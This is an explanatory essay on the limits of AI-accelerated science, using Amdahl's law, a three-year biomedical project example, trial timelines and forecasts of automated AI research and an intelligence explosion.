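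Newer models have clearly helped with design in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two outside companies made and tested proteins that Claude designed to bind to 15 targets, and found ones that worked for 14. But people chose the targets, and binding strength is easy to measure.

No series of comparable results shows whether machthe hypotheses machines propose are improving. The co-scientist, Robin, Kosmos and the ART search worked on different problems, and their developers reported a handful of successes without testing most of what the systems proposed. Four striking results in 19 months could mean that the hypotheses are getting better, or that companies are testing more of them.

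To compare an old model with a new one fairly, researchers would give both the same questions and test a random sample of each model's hypotheses, rather than the most promising ones. If 10% of the old model's hypotheses were true and 20% of the new one's, researchers would need about 200 experiments per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At $5,000 each, the 400 experiments would cost $2 million.

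## If every research task were done at expert level, how much faster would discovery go?

Suppose machines learn to propose hypotheses as well as the best scientists, and to plan, program, analyse and write equally well in a hundredth of the time. Discovery still wouldn't be a hundred times faster, because much of a research project is spent waiting for cells, patients, instruments and reviewers.

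### The bottleneck formula

Computer designers met this problem when they began dividing programs between processors. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and these soon take up most of the time, however many processors share the rest. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the usual formula, Amdahl's law, which works for research too. If a share s of a project's time becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

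1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If thinking and writing take 60% of a project's time and machines do them 100 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its original time, which makes it about 2.46 times as fast. Even if machines did this work instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

| Share of the project that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
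|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Dario Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains this with the same formula, assuming that 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time. That split limits the speedup to ten times, which fits the ten-year end of Amodei's range, but five years would require insight to be only 5% of the work. Nobody has measured these shares for biology as a whole.

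### A three-year project in biology

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example, an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten.

| What speeds up | Length of project | Speed-up |
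|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | None |
| Laboratory work only, 25 times | 27.4 months | 1.3 times |
| Both kinds of work, 2 times | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
| Mental work only, 100 times | 12.2 months | 3 times |
| Mental work 100 times, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In the last row, the cells and animals account for three of the 3.6 months, so still faster machines would hardly help.

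The factors of 100 and 25 come from systems doing particular tasks under good conditions. One program, for example, took five minutes to do an analysis of gene activity that normally takes specialists 10 to 12 hours. Whole projects speed up much less. A company that runs experiments for scientists by remote control claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, but says its customers publish only twice as fast.

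The example also overstates how much AI could speed up paperwork, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except running the experiments as mental work, including ethics approval and peer review. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, though each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. A machine can easily save the six hours, but most of the 17 weeks is spent waiting for busy people. If peer review still took 17 weeks, the 3.6-month project would take about seven and a half months. Other scientists could read a preprint in the meantime, so the wait would delay publication more than discovery.

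Hebenstreit's group asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took six years on average, and 73% of that time went on mental work. Seven of the eight thought a 100-fold speed-up was too optimistic for generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25-fold was too optimistic for running experiments. Eight people is a tiny sample, and they were judging machines that don't exist yet, but they knew how the time on their own projects had been spent. One noted that taking blood from 200 people takes a set amount of time.

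### Does cheap thinking change the work?

Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same. But a better scientist might need fewer experiments, which would shrink the slow part as well. Suppose better choices eliminate three-quarters of the experiments in the project where thinking takes 60% of the time. The project would then take 0.006 + 0.1 = 0.106 of its original time, making it over nine times as fast instead of two and a half.

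Running simulations first can reduce the number of experiments needed. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Machines propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but has time on its instruments to test only two. Each test is worth far more than a test of a random candidate, provided the simulations rejected the right ones.

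How much experimental work AI can replace depends on the field. AlphaFold's predictions often save months of measurement, but programs that predict how a cell responds to a changed gene still struggle to beat simple averages. In psychology, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward an automated science of the mind* that researchers try out experiments on simulated participants and run only the most promising ones on people. They haven't measured how much time this would save, and they warn that the simulated participants may drift towards average behaviour or behave plausibly for the wrong reasons. Ross King told Robohub that many AI companies don't appreciate the need for laboratories, because AI and simulation have served them so well.

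AI that can do expert-level thinking also lets scientists run more projects at once. Ten laboratories can answer ten questions in the time one laboratory takes to answer one, but no answer arrives sooner. The gain is large when the questions are independent and small when each depends on the answer to the last. Running more projects also requires more facilities, and DeBardeleben points out that particle accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have limited schedules, however many good proposals they receive. His argument that facilities will matter more suits his employer, the American national laboratory Los Alamos, but this point is hard to dispute.

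The best evidence of a whole field speeding up comes from a mathematics problem that needs no laboratory work. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and can reach any other point within a given number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the records for 126 versions of it. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records set between January and early October 2026, far more than in earlier years, across 80 of the versions. He cautions that earlier reporting was incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible.

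Evidence from the rest of science is weaker. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds a strong correlation between using AI and supercomputers together and producing research that is both highly novel and highly influential. But leading research groups are probably more likely to get time on a supercomputer. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) mentions a potential 100-fold acceleration, but this is only a projection.

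More thinking may also stop helping if no new evidence comes in, and at some point laboratory work becomes more useful than more ideas. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which a system kept combining scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds it was still finding new connections, but its new concepts had stopped getting further from the starting point.

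### How far ahead can anyone predict?

In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days. To forecast two days further ahead with the same accuracy, we would have to halve the starting error. If we do that by averaging independent measurements, we need four times as many. Ten extra days would require five halvings, and so about a thousand times as many measurements (4⁵ = 1,024).

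Sotala discusses the argument that extra intelligence soon stops being useful because it can't replace missing measurements. He replies that even if prediction has a limit, people may not be close to it. Learned weather models have since beaten the best physics model using the same kind of observations that forecasters already had, which supports his reply. The limit also applies only to some questions. We may never be able to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but we can still find out how rain forms.

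### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes the more general argument that AI can never solve all of science. He treats everything that happens in nature as a computation. To predict a system without following it step by step, we would need a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. But according to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, the computations in nature, brains and machines are all equally sophisticated beyond the simplest cases. Many systems can therefore be predicted only by working through each step, a limit he calls computational irreducibility.

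His best-known example is rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells one step at a time. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram had expected such simple rules to behave simply, but rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random. Nobody knows a quicker way to find the millionth row than to work out all the rows before it.

He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar system and had it continue the pattern. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the details wrong in the complicated parts.

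The principle behind this argument is Wolfram's own conjecture, and nobody has proved it. If it is true, it limits people just as much as machines, as Wolfram accepts, so it gives no reason to think that human scientists will stay ahead. He also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that science has mostly worked in these. A machine that found the pockets much faster than people do would speed up science greatly without solving all of it.

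His experiment tested a small network that had to guess the pattern. A modern AI agent could instead write a program for the rule and run it to get the exact answer. Irreducible computations can also be fast, since a computer can run thousands of steps of rule 30 in a moment. The argument matters more for something like a living cell, because simulating every atom in it would take far longer than watching a real one.

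### Waiting for patients

A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years. If a new drug takes four years to invent and six to test on people, a machine that invented it instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, making the process only about 1.7 times as fast.

AI could still save some of the six years. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients. Choosing better drugs might matter more. If better choices raised the success rate in trials from one drug in ten to one in two, each successful drug would require two trials on average instead of ten, though each trial would take as long as before.

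### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The formula treats a project as a fixed amount of work, but later discoveries may take more work than earlier ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers in fields including computer chips, farming and drug development. The usual explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first.

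Suppose the work needed for each advance doubles with every ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. If the research workforce suddenly became a hundred times larger, it would make about 30 years' worth of progress in the first year, but only about another 30 years' worth over the next nine, because it would have used up the easier ideas. Progress over the decade would average about six times today's pace. The doubling rate is invented, but any steady rise in difficulty has a similar effect.

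King interprets the trend differently. He told Robohub that the average economic benefit per scientist is falling, and took this as evidence that humans are getting worse at science. Machines could reverse the decline if he is right, but if the cause is that the remaining problems are harder, machines will have to be much better than today's scientists just to maintain the current pace of discovery.

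AI research may escape this trap because it produces more and better researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a number, r, which is roughly how many times the effective workforce doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, but fades if r is below 1, because rising difficulty then outweighs the growth in the workforce.

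Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, fully automated AI research would become ten times faster than today's within about 18 months if nothing else slowed it, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model.

AI researchers also have to wait, as biologists do for yeast to grow. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and experiments need computing power. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't cause such an acceleration, though nobody outside AI companies has enough data to settle this.

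The feedback is even weaker in other fields. A new battery doesn't add research capacity, so progress in batteries speeds up only if the machines that study them improve or laboratories can test more of them.

### Can scientists keep up?

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October showed how much work reviewers might soon face. With three reviewers per manuscript and six hours per review, checking them once would take about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is optimistic because the six-hour figure comes from ordinary journals, and a hard proof can take weeks to check. According to DeBardeleben, the slow part of mathematics is now checking results, correcting them and absorbing them into what mathematicians know.

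In Hebenstreit's survey, researchers found large speed-ups more believable for preparing papers than for designing experiments. Machines can do some of the checking, but AI reviewers miss some errors and can be too lenient, as Sakana AI's was. DeBardeleben adds that several models may agree on the same mistake because they learned from similar data. Independent measurements are a better check than review by a similar model, but they require waiting for experiments again.

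All eight of Hebenstreit's researchers thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and results would hold progress back, and six called it a major or crucial limit. How much this matters depends on who uses the results. A machine can build on another machine's proof even if no person understands it, but a hospital deciding whether to use a new drug needs someone who can judge the evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

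Understanding may also become rarer. Young scientists learn to recognize suspicious results by running experiments, making mistakes and cleaning up bad data. DeBardeleben warns that if machines take over this work, laboratories will have to find other ways to train the people who check the machines.

A faster scientific community could also explore less. The narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues linked to AI use is too small to hold science back much by itself, but it could become more serious if a few similar models choose most of the questions. Each project in a programme might look sensible even if they all rested on the same false assumption. DeBardeleben wants laboratories to set aside some capacity for experiments that could prove the programme wrong. He also hopes using several models will help, though the twelve models in Bisht and colleagues' experiment proposed much the same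 ideas.

### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of automated science range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they describe different events.

A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues drew attention because its co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say that some tentative extrapolations point to AI doing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They consider an intelligence explosion possible but not certain, and define it as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less.

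The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. An earlier forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), was about a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

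| Source | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 (a tentative extrapolation) |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | AI does Nobel-level research by itself | By 2050 (a goal) |

OpenAI and Kitano set goals for their own projects, and people tend to choose such goals partly to attract talent and money. Even so, most of these dates could be right at once, because a machine might do months of AI research in 2028 and still be well short of Nobel-level work in biology.

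The forecasters do disagree about whether AI will learn to judge which research is worth doing. Anyone who extrapolates from the length of the tasks AI can complete assumes that a machine able to work for months will also have this judgement. King doubts that today's methods will produce it. In April he told Robohub that AI systems can't recognise deep analogies and are nowhere near the kind of thinking found at the start of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. Until large language models arrived, he had thought the chances of meeting the 2050 goal were falling. He thinks these models have made success much more likely but won't be enough by themselves.

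Chan and colleagues also differ from King on whether faster AI research would quickly speed up everything else. They take the possibility seriously, but concede that even AI far better than people might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. King's answer is to build more and larger automated laboratories. He compares today's research groups, with one professor and a few students, to the cottage industries before factories.
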